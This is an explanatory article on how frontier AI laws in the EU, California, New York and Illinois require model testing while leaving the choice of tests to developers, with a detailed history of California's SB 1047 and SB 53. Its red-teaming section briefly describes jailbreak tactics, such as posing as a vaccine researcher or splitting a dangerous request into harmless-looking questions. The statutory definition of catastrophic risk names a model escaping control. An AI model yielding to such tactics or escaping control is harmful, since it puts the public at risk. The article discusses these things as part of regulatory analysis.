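# How frontier AI laws require testing without naming the tests

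## What must a law decide when it requires AI testing?

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws since 2024, and members of the US Congress have proposed several more. Most of these measures require a developer to examine its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Few name the tests. The developer usually picks them and decides what result would be too dangerous.

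A law must specify which models it covers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability, but capability is awkward to write into a statute. Most laws therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations.

### Exams, attacks and trials with beginners

An evaluation is any structured attempt to find out what a model can or will do. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The Virology Capabilities Test is a typical example. Virology experts developed and reviewed its 279 questions on laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong.

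Even when an exam is fixed, testers can choose which questions to use. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), testers of the AI model Beam dropped 172 questions that need images, so their score covers only 107 questions, not the full benchmark. A score is also hard to interpret on its own. The biosecurity group SecureBio reports that 31% correct on a related test about human pathogens beats the median expert biologist, even when the experts answer questions from their own areas.

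In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model do harm or break its safeguards. Suppose a model refuses a plain request for instructions on growing a dangerous virus. A red-teamer might pose as a vaccine researcher and ask again, or split the request into twenty harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. If one of these tricks works, the safeguard has failed, whatever the model scored on an exam. The result is harder to interpret if none works, because a more patient attacker might still have got through. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of nine frontier AI laws, bills and voluntary schemes, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's warning that sophisticated attackers can often bypass current safeguards.

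To study how much difference a model would make to a real person, researchers give beginners a task, let some of them use a model, and compare the results. Exams and attacks don't measure this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which it describes as the largest and longest so far. Access to AI models reduced the time and the number of attempts that people needed to succeed at cell culture. But the paper concludes that models' strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much they help in the laboratory. Beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The participants had only four hours of training beforehand, so people with more practice at prompting might have done better.

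Another study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), used only computer-based tasks. It had two small groups of participants. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, and 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience did longer coding tasks, typically one each. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, so the same questions can measure either what a model knows or what a beginner can do with its help. A model may seem more dangerous on an exam than in a laboratory, so whoever chooses the test has considerable influence over the result.

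### The parts of a testing duty

A testing duty is a legal obligation to evaluate a model, whatever verb the statute uses. Drafters must decide which models it covers, which harms the developer must test for, who chooses the tests, what result makes release illegal, who sees the results, who checks them, and what the penalty is for a breach. A law can be strict on some of these points and vague on others.

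The laws decide what to cover mostly by numerical thresholds. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's client alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California, New York and Illinois all set theirs at models trained with 10^26 operations and put heavier duties on developers with annual gross revenue above $500 million. The EU's strictest duties start at 10^25 operations, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true figures are probably higher, since developers of recent models often keep their compute secret.

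A law's definition of harm determines what testers have to look for. The three state laws share nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The laws exclude harm from information that is already public, which encourages careful testers to ask what the model adds to an ordinary web search. The EU's list also includes large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, neither of which a virology exam can test.

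A law must also decide which test results, if any, should stop a release. Developers call this a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which their own plans require stronger safeguards. A law can set the level, tell the developer to set one, or attach no consequence to any result. CSIS notes that an early version of New York's act would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models, but legislators removed the provision. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model was so good at finding security holes in software. CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled that decision and that another company might have decided differently. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, that would change this by requiring approval before any advanced model is released.

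Test results may go to the public, a regulator, an auditor or nobody. State laws rely on transparency reports, which developers publish when they release a model and can usually redact. An auditor may see more. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of a June 2026 congressional draft called the Great American AI Act, notes that the draft would have required developers to show auditors unredacted material.

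An auditor can check whether the developer followed its plan or whether the plan was any good. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028, but California and New York do not require such audits. The congressional draft would have had auditors also judge whether a developer's risk controls were adequate. Another federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test their models.

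New York and Illinois allow civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California allows up to $1 million per violation. The size of a fine is less informative than what triggers it. If a law only requires developers to publish a plan and follow it, a developer that fully follows a weak plan faces no fine.

### Who picks the test

The choice of test can be made in four places. Legislators can write the test into the statute, which makes it binding and public but hard to change. Such a rule can become outdated, as American meat inspection shows. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) recounts that federal law requires inspectors to stay on site in meat plants and check carcasses by sight and smell, a routine known as "poke and sniff". Concern then grew about microbial contamination, which is hard to detect that way.

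A statute can instead leave the choice to a regulator, who names the tests in rules and can revise them without a new vote in the legislature. Under the SAFE AI Act, for example, the government would set the safety standards. A third option is to leave the choice to a standards body, an organisation whose expert committees write technical specifications. The law then refers to the current specification, and the main debate over the test takes place in the committee.

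A law can also let the developer choose the tests. The state laws require a large developer to publish a safety framework, which is its own written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. Illinois lists ten topics for the plan, including risk thresholds and review before deployment, and the developer supplies the content. The EU has a mixed arrangement, in which the AI Act states the evaluation duty in broad terms and a separate Code of Practice, which companies may sign, provides the detail.

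### Methods, outcomes and management

Coglianese and Lazer, two scholars of regulation then at Harvard, sorted rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. Technology-based rules, more commonly called prescriptive rules, govern what a firm does by requiring a particular technology or procedure. Outcome duties, which Coglianese and Lazer call performance-based rules, govern results. For example, a rule might limit workers' exposure to a chemical but let the employer decide how to meet the limit. Management-based rules apply earlier, at the planning stage. They require the firm to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and, in most versions, follow it.

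For biological risk, a prescriptive law would require every developer to run the Virology Capabilities Test. An outcome duty would forbid the release of any model that gives beginners more than a stated amount of help, and leave developers to work out how to stay below that limit. A management-based law would require each developer to write down how it will assess biological risk and how it will respond to the results. A law can also combine these types, for example by naming a test and setting a maximum score.

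Food safety is the clearest example of management-based regulation. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to use a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. The firm lists what could go wrong at each stage of production, identifies the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, such as a cooking step, and sets a limit for each. It also decides how and how often to check each limit and what to do when a batch fails, and it keeps records of all this. The government publishes guides with examples, but the firm picks its own limits, much as an AI developer picks its own capability thresholds.

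In the food system, firms do not need advance approval for their plans, but the department can later find a plan inadequate and hold the firm in violation. Inspectors can also take their own samples, so the department does not have to rely on the firm's measurements alone.

Other schemes have weaker enforcement. Massachusetts required large users of toxic chemicals to analyse their use and write reduction plans, which a state-authorised planner had to certify. The state did not require users to carry out the plans, which stayed confidential. The federal rules on chemical accidents go further by requiring a compliance audit every three years. "Management-based" can therefore describe anything from a compulsory planning exercise to a plan that inspectors check, so a reader can learn little from the label alone about how strict a law is. Coglianese and Lazer even count disclosure rules as an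 elementary form, where the aim is to make managers pay attention to risks by requiring them to report on those risks.

According to the paper, which type of regulation a government should use depends on how easily it can measure the outcome and how similar the regulated firms are, both to one another and over time. Outcome duties suit cases where the outcome is easy to measure, and prescriptive rules suit similar firms with stable technology. Management-based regulation has its strongest case where measurement is hard and the firms vary or change quickly, because there the firms know much more than the regulator about what would work. Coglianese and Lazer call its benefits only potential, because a firm's private interest only partly overlaps with the public's. A regulator that cannot make firms take the public goal seriously should expect them to skip the costly parts of their plans.

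### From company policy to statute

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both called for testing models for dangerous abilities as they improve and tying stronger safeguards to stated levels of ability. In May 2024 leading AI companies, 20 by CSIS's count, signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a pledge to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks.

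Legislators then turned parts of this practice into law. CSIS found that the state bills closest to what companies already did passed, while the most demanding failed. It also doubts that the companies' practice was very good. It cites several gradings, including one by the organisation SaferAI that scored companies on the maturity of their risk management and gave the best of them 34%. CSIS treats such grades as an argument for binding rules, but they are equally a reason for caution about rules that copy the companies' own documents.

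Companies have continued to make voluntary promises alongside the statutes. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a self-regulatory approach built on independent audits and internal controls. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

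### An invented developer

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, makes the differences between the laws easier to see. It has annual revenue of $2 billion and spent $300 million training a model with 3×10^26 operations. Its revenue is four times the $500 million threshold in the state laws. Its training compute is three times the usual American threshold and thirty times the EU's. A $1 million fine would equal 0.05% of its annual revenue.

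Before release, Larkfield runs an in-house test of how much the model helps with biological weapons. The result falls just below the threshold at which Larkfield's own safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Larkfield hasn't cheated, but it chose both the test and the threshold. A harder benchmark or a trial with beginners might have put the model above the threshold or well below it. Under each law, it matters whether anyone outside Larkfield would learn how close the result was, and whether they could do anything about it.

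### Timeline

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's AI regulation act on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). On 23 July, House members proposed the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on transparency and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

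| Date | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary |
| June 2024 | EU AI Act | Law; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Dead after the governor's veto |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Voluntary |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Law; in force since 1 January 2026 |
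| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Law, with 2026 amendments; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Discussion draft |
| June 2026 | White House executive order on pre-release access to models | Voluntary for companies |
| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, since revised; not law |
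| September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Voluntary |
| December 2026 | MONITOR Act | Federal bill; not law |
| December 2026 | SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft |

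## How did the testing clause in California's SB 1047 change before the veto?

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill's drafts and the committee reports on them are public, so readers can follow its testing clause through several rewrites in seven months.

Early drafts of SB 1047 required developers to run tests good enough to rule out danger and to follow outside safety guidance. The final bill required them to take care in their testing and to consider the guidance. Developers chose the tests in every version.

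| | March 2024 | June 2024, with committee amendments | Final bill, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, or similar performance on common benchmarks | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute |
| What the developer's plan had to identify | Specific tests and results that "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability | Specific tests that give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | A testing procedure that takes "reasonable care" to evaluate unreasonable risk |
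| Outside guidance | Follow it | Consider it | Consider it |
| Exemption for models judged safe | Yes | Abolished | None |
| Details that let others repeat the tests | In the plan, before training | In the plan, before training | In a record of the tests, before release |

### Benchmarks in the scope clause

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a report on the March version, describes two ways for a model to fall under the bill. It could be trained with more than 10^26 operations, or it could be likely to perform similarly to such a model on "commonly used benchmarks". The committee explained that the benchmark condition would keep powerful models under the bill as technology advanced. A developer with a better training method might match a 10^26-operation model with a third of the operations, and a compute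 threshold alone would not cover the new model.

These benchmarks measured general performance, so a high score didn't establish whether a model could help someone grow a virus. Wiener told the committee that average performance rises predictably with training compute, while performance on any single task is harder to predict. On this reasoning, size and general scores can identify models that need testing for dangerous abilities, but they can't replace the testing. Wiener also said it was not yet possible to specify all the appropriate safety guidelines in full detail, which helps explain why the bill used benchmarks to decide who had to test but named none in the testing duty.

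The scope clause also contained a drafting slip. Its compute condition applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Read literally, the condition did not cover a model trained in 2025, however large, so only the benchmark condition could apply to it. According to a footnote in the committee's report, the words were left over from earlier amendments, and Wiener agreed to delete them. In the benchmark condition, the same words fixed the standard of comparison at what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, so that more efficient models in later years would still be covered.

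A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the definition uncertain, predicted that its thresholds would be obsolete within a year, and argued that small models can be riskier than large ones. The committee agreed that the definition lacked clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks were commonly used.

By June the bill had dropped the benchmark condition. It now covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the compute cost more than $100 million, along with new models made by heavily fine-tuning a covered one (training it further on new data). A developer can work out both figures from its own records, so the new definition was much clearer. But it no longer covered cheaper models of equal ability. A state body could revise the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could lower the $100 million floor.

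### The safety determination and its removal

The March version required developers to determine, before training a covered model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, they had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing a margin for safety and considering how people might modify the model later. A hazardous capability was one that made certain disasters significantly easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

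A developer that could make the determination certified it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and was then exempt from most of the bill's duties. Before training, a developer that couldn't make it had to set up security measures and write a safety and security protocol, SB 1047's name for a safety framework. After training, it had to test the model as the protocol specified. If the tests ruled out a hazardous capability, the developer could certify the model at that point. Otherwise it had to add safeguards before release, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

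Under the bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer could be excused from the testing duty if its model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. But general scores are a poor guide to particular skills. A model trained mostly on biology papers might do badly on a general benchmark and still give dangerous advice about pathogens.

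The early bill also came close to letting outsiders name the tests. Developers had to follow all "covered guidance". This included guidance from the Frontier Model Division and from NIST, the federal standards agency, as well as industry best practices, such as the testing procedures of companies with comparable models. If NIST had recommended a particular biology test, developers would probably have had to run it. A determination was unreasonable if the developer overlooked a weakness in testing that another developer of a comparable model had already identified.

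By June the determination was now called the limited duty exemption, and a committee in the Assembly, the legislature's other house, proposed to abolish it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) reports the Chamber of Commerce's complaint that developers had to make the determination before training, but needed a trained model to test. The Senate committee had answered in April that a developer only had to determine whether it could make the finding, and could still train the model if it couldn't. The Assembly committee still found the arrangement confusing. It added that the bill treated models above a certain size as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely.

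After this change, benchmark scores had no legal effect of their own, and no test result could exempt a covered model from the bill. The bill now required every developer of such a model to write a protocol and assess the risks. This removed an easy exemption for careless or over-optimistic developers, but it also meant more work for developers whose models were plainly weaker than those already on the market.

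### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The June amendments kept a demanding testing clause but changed what the tests had to rule out, from a dangerous ability in the March version to an unreasonable risk. The protocol had to identify specific tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its modified copies posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill's term for mass casualties and similar disasters. Risk depends on safeguards as well as ability, so a model that can produce dangerous information about pathogens may pose little risk if it reliably refuses to do so.

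Reasonable assurance required a developer to vouch for a conclusion about its model, though the bill's definition did not demand full or practical certainty. In August the legislature changed the standard to reasonable care, according to the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Courts use this standard in negligence cases, where they compare what someone did with what a careful person would have done in the same position. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that existing law already requires everyone to take reasonable care.

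The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required the protocol to identify "a testing procedure" instead of the "specific tests" required earlier. The procedure had to evaluate with reasonable care whether the model or its derivatives pose an unreasonable risk.

Suppose a developer uses the best tests available and its model passes, but a user later gets weapons instructions from it with a trick nobody had tried before. Under the June clause, the state could argue that the tests had not been sufficient. The developer would reply that assurance isn't certainty, and it might win, but the dispute would be about what the tests had established. Under the final clause, the dispute would be about the developer's conduct, and its use of the best available tests would be a strong defence. A developer that had chosen an easy test because it expected a good score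 would struggle to defend itself under either clause.

### What developers had to do before training and before release

The final bill required developers to write a plan before training a model and to assess the model before using or releasing it. The plan had to state its requirements objectively, with enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. A promise to run a named exam and delay release if the model scored above 40% would have met this standard, but a promise to "test thoroughly for biological risks" would not. The developer still chose the exam and the score, but had to take reasonable care in doing so.

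The plan also had to describe how the testing procedure assessed the risks of post-training modifications, such as fine-tuning the model, connecting it to new tools or removing its safeguards. This is difficult because small changes can matter a great deal. The Assembly committee cited OpenAI's guidance that behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Leaked figures, which the committee warned might be unreliable, put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Yet the version before the committee held the original developer responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned with almost a third of the threshold compute. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of such copies.

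The bill as introduced came closest to prescribing a method in its rule on modified models. It required tests to account for fine-tuning and other modifications by outside experts trying to bring out the model's dangerous abilities, which is a form of red-teaming. The final bill dropped the outside experts and required the developer to explain how its tests dealt with modifications, including the possibility that someone would use the model to modify a model or build another covered model.

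Before releasing a model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. This duty would have covered in-house work such as writing the company's own software. The final bill kept a threshold of $500 million in damage, although the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, had warned the Senate committee that this would be very hard to assess in early testing. Testers can measure whether a model finds a security hole, but to turn that into a damage estimate they have to assume who would attack, which systems would fail and how long repairs would take.

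Developers also had to record the specific tests and results they used, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. They had to keep the record for as long as the model was available, plus five years. The June version required this level of detail in the protocol, before training. In a letter to the Assembly dated 23 July, Anthropic (2024) objected that training can take months and that a developer can't describe every later test precisely before training starts. The final bill moved the requirement to the assessment stage, where developers had to record the tests they had used "as and when reasonably possible".

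This change was useful because a developer could add a better test that appeared during training without departing from a fixed list. The drawback was that developers no longer had to commit to their tests in advance, which would have kept them from waiting for the results and choosing the most flattering ones. Under the final bill, the main protection against this was the plan's description of the testing procedure, which could be fairly general. The bill also didn't require the developer to publish the test record, although an auditor could see it during the yearly outside audit.

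A separate clause banned developers from releasing a model, or using it beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. An earlier draft told developers to "refrain" from release, and the Assembly committee thought this might only require them to try. The final version was a plain ban, but it gave no score or probability at which a risk became unreasonable. A developer would have had to make that judgement before release, and a court might have had to review it later.

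Courts would have had four factors to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with comparably powerful models
- the quality and rigour of its work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risks

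None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak plan could still have lost its case. The comparison with other developers could have raised standards over time by giving each company a reason to keep up with the most careful ones. It would have worked less well if the whole industry tested poorly. A plan as good as everyone else's would then have looked acceptable, unless the court gave more weight to the rigour of the developer's own work.

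### Guidance due by 2027

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. The guidance could have included "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developers' duties, so the agency could have recommended particular tests or a minimum standard for trials with beginners. The guidance would have had to be consistent with that of NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, would also have had to approve it.

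Despite the word "requirements", developers only had to "consider" the guidance, whereas the first drafts had required them to implement it. The agency could make binding rules only on the compute thresholds and the conduct of audits.

Voluntary guidance can still affect a court case. If the agency had recommended a virology exam and a developer had skipped it without good reason, the state's lawyers would surely have used this as evidence of carelessness. Anthropic (2024) raised a related worry in a letter to Newsom on 21 August. The same agency would write both the voluntary guidance and the binding audit rules, and auditors would have to judge compliance with a law that repeatedly refers to reasonable care. Anthropic expected this to work out but was concerned that the wording was ambiguous. California might have ended up with something close to an official list of tests, but nobody can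 know, because the veto came more than two years before the guidance was due.

### Larkfield under SB 1047

The final bill would have covered Larkfield, the invented developer. If the whole $300 million it spent on training was the market price of the compute, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of that cost, or $30 million, for a first violation and 30%, or $90 million, for later violations. These sums are 1.5% and 4.5% of Larkfield's annual revenue, and both are far above the $1 million maximum in SB 53, California's current law.

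But the state could have collected these fines only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent risk to public safety. If Larkfield had chosen a careless biology test and nothing had gone wrong, it would probably have paid nothing. A court could still have ordered it to change its testing or withdraw the model, because the final bill allowed such orders without harm or imminent risk. The introduced version instead limited preventive court orders to cases of harm or imminent risk and put no such limit on fines.

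Larkfield's biology result fell just below its own threshold for stronger safeguards. Under the March version, this narrow pass might not have been enough for a positive safety determination, because the developer also had to rule out that the model was close to having a hazardous capability. The final bill had no such explicit margin, so Larkfield would have had to argue that its threshold was sensible and its test rigorous. Relying on a multiple-choice exam would have counted against it if its competitors ran trials with beginners.

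State officials would have had a chance to notice the narrow result, because within 30 days of release Larkfield would have had to send the attorney general a statement with the outcome of its assessment and a description of its testing. The public would have seen a redacted protocol, which contains the test plan but not necessarily the results.

### Too vague or too prescriptive

The industry coalition also complained of vagueness outside the scope clause, telling the Senate committee that nobody could be sure what would count as "industry best practices" or which standard-setting organisations developers had to follow. It wanted the legislature to let the US AI Safety Institute finish its work first. Wiener replied that the wording was intentionally open because the field would keep changing.

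The Senate committee had some sympathy for both sides. It called the language "arguably overly vague" and noted how often the word "reasonable" appeared. It wanted concrete benchmarks and standards that would give developers clear direction and let prosecutors hold them to it. The legislature never supplied any. Instead it adopted a standard of reasonable care, which left the choice of test just as open. A company's lawyers would have known how to argue about that standard because it has a long history in the courts. An industry coalition still opposed the bill on 23 August, arguing in a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024) that the bill's effects went far beyond the big technology companies.

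In its July letter, Anthropic made almost the opposite complaint. The bill named no tests, but the state could sue a developer whose testing fell short of reasonable assurance, even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic considered this too prescriptive for such a young field. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety framework, and the first product launch under it had still revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic warned that state officials with no experience of building frontier models might be wrong about which precautions work, and that the law could then lock the industry into poor ones.

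Anthropic proposed requiring companies to publish a protocol but letting them decide what was in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act against a company that failed to publish or carry out its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. This would have protected companies like Anthropic from most lawsuits over the quality of their tests. The proposal relied heavily on the threat of damages, which can't reverse mass casualties and which a company may be unable to pay.

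The legislature accepted many of Anthropic's suggestions. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists the removal of the Frontier Model Division, the removal of criminal penalties for perjury and the move to a reasonable care standard. The quality of a developer's protocol also became a factor in judging its conduct, as Anthropic had asked. In its August letter, Anthropic described the amended bill as about halfway between its own version and the original, and concluded that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs. It still had concerns about the audits and about court orders issued before any harm occurred.

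In its August letter, Anthropic also made a good argument against relying on disclosure alone. It warned that companies required only to disclose their practices could declare very weak ones and face nothing worse than public disapproval. The final bill's reasonable-care standard addressed this problem, although the state could seek fines only once harm had happened or was imminent.

### Standards that did not yet exist

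Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the science of AI safety was in its infancy (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations that the bill depended on "significantly underdeveloped", and said that no standardised evaluation existed that could confirm with confidence that a model might cause a critical harm. She also objected that firms would have to follow voluntary guidance that nobody had written yet.

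Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered four days later that much of this material did exist. NIST had just published a detailed draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, and leading developers had made testing commitments at the Seoul summit. He argued that references to outside standards would let the law develop with the field, and that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for complete clarity on standards.

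Lofgren overstated the role of the guidance. By the time she wrote, the bill required developers to consider it, not to adhere to it. Her point about evaluations was stronger, and Wiener did not fully answer it. Draft guidance on good practice can help a company organise its testing, but it is not a standard test for the ability to cause a catastrophe. The reasonable-care standard, added a few days later, made this gap less of a legal problem because it required only what a careful developer could do with the tests available, but it could not improve those tests. On 19 August, members of Congress wrote to the Assembly's speaker that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity but that substantial problems remained (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

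### The veto

Newsom objected mostly to which models the bill covered. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he complained that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" when a large system performed them. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that he also warned of a "false sense of security", because the bill targeted large, expensive models and left out smaller, specialised ones. He thought the bill should have considered whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

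Newsom had a point that small models can be dangerous. A specialised biology model could pose a serious risk even if it was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and the bill would not have required its developer to test it. The benchmark condition in the March version would have covered some smaller models, but only those that matched the large ones in general performance. His objection about basic functions is weaker. A general-purpose model can summarise emails for one user and help another plan an attack, so a developer can't judge its risks from its ordinary uses. Under SB 1047, a model's size determined whether it needed testing, and the developer then had to examine what it could do.

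Newsom also wrote that California should not settle for a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that companies should adopt safety protocols. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found this hard to reconcile with the veto, since the bill would mainly have made companies write, publish and follow protocols of their own choosing. The required tests would also have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted, although much of it would have stayed in company files.

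Newsom then convened a working group of academics and industry experts, and Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. That phrase describes the binding guidance of March 2024 better than the final testing clause, which would have had each developer write its own procedure.

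## What does California's SB 53 require developers to assess and disclose?

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Developers choose the tests and thresholds and decide whether to release the model. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

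### What the working group recommended

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom convened after the veto, published its final report in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group. Its main concern was the lack of public evidence about what AI models can do. AI companies know far more about this than anyone else, and the group wanted more of that knowledge made public so that later policy could be based on it.

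The group argued that outsiders should be able to check what AI companies claim, an approach it called "trust but verify". It pointed to tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and cancer, and to oil companies, which publicly stressed uncertainty about global warming while their internal research predicted it accurately. It did not accuse AI companies of similar motives.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy called for more public information on how developers get their data, manage safety, protect their models from theft and test before release, and on how people use the models afterwards. It recommended that developers disclose how long outside evaluators had access to the model, whether the developer paid them and whether it restricted what they could say, so that the public would know how rigorous and independent the evaluation had been.

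The group also argued that developers cannot fully understand the risks alone. Outside evaluators are more numerous and varied than a company's own staff and have less reason to please the company. Many companies' terms of service forbid this kind of research, so the group favoured a legal safe harbour for people who do it in the public interest. It did not recommend any particular test and described current evaluation methods as immature.

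SB 53 adopted part of this advice. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, describes the bill as a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. The law covers safety and security practices, assessments before release, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It contains no safe harbour for outside researchers and no duty to report how people use a model.

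The legislature also went against the group's advice on scope. The group had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and possibly risky models. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers above the $500 million revenue threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations quoted this warning when they opposed the bill. The legislature responded in the findings at the start of the law that smaller companies might pose serious risks in future and that it might then need to legislate again.

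### How "testing procedures" dropped out

The version before the Assembly in July 2025 came closer to requiring testing. According to *SB 53* (2025), a 16 July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have had to describe "in specific detail" the testing procedures they used to assess catastrophic risk and state how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments.

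The July bill required developers to disclose the results of their risk assessments when they released a model. They also had to disclose the details the working group had recommended about outside evaluators, including their access, their independence and any limits on what they could disclose. Even this version did not forbid releasing a model that would pose a catastrophic risk, but it required the developer to explain why it was releasing the model anyway.

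Wiener then agreed to add capability thresholds. The Assembly committee had noticed that Google and OpenAI, in recent reports, described their findings more in terms of thresholds than testing procedures. Google, for example, had reported that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an "early warning" threshold for help with cyberattacks, meaning a later version might soon reach the critical level. The committee reasoned that outside experts could test models against the same thresholds to verify what developers reported.

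This works only if the outsiders know how the developer measured the model against the threshold, because the same model can be above it on one kind of test and below it on another. The final law kept the thresholds but dropped the requirement to describe testing procedures, which makes the committee's check much harder to carry out.

By September, amendments had also removed several other provisions. The bill now required developers to publish summaries of their assessments and results, and to state only the "extent" to which outside evaluators took part. Developers no longer had to explain a risky release or tell the attorney general when a model first reached one of their thresholds. The amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to the committee's September analysis, they narrowed the bill to address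 its opponents' concerns.

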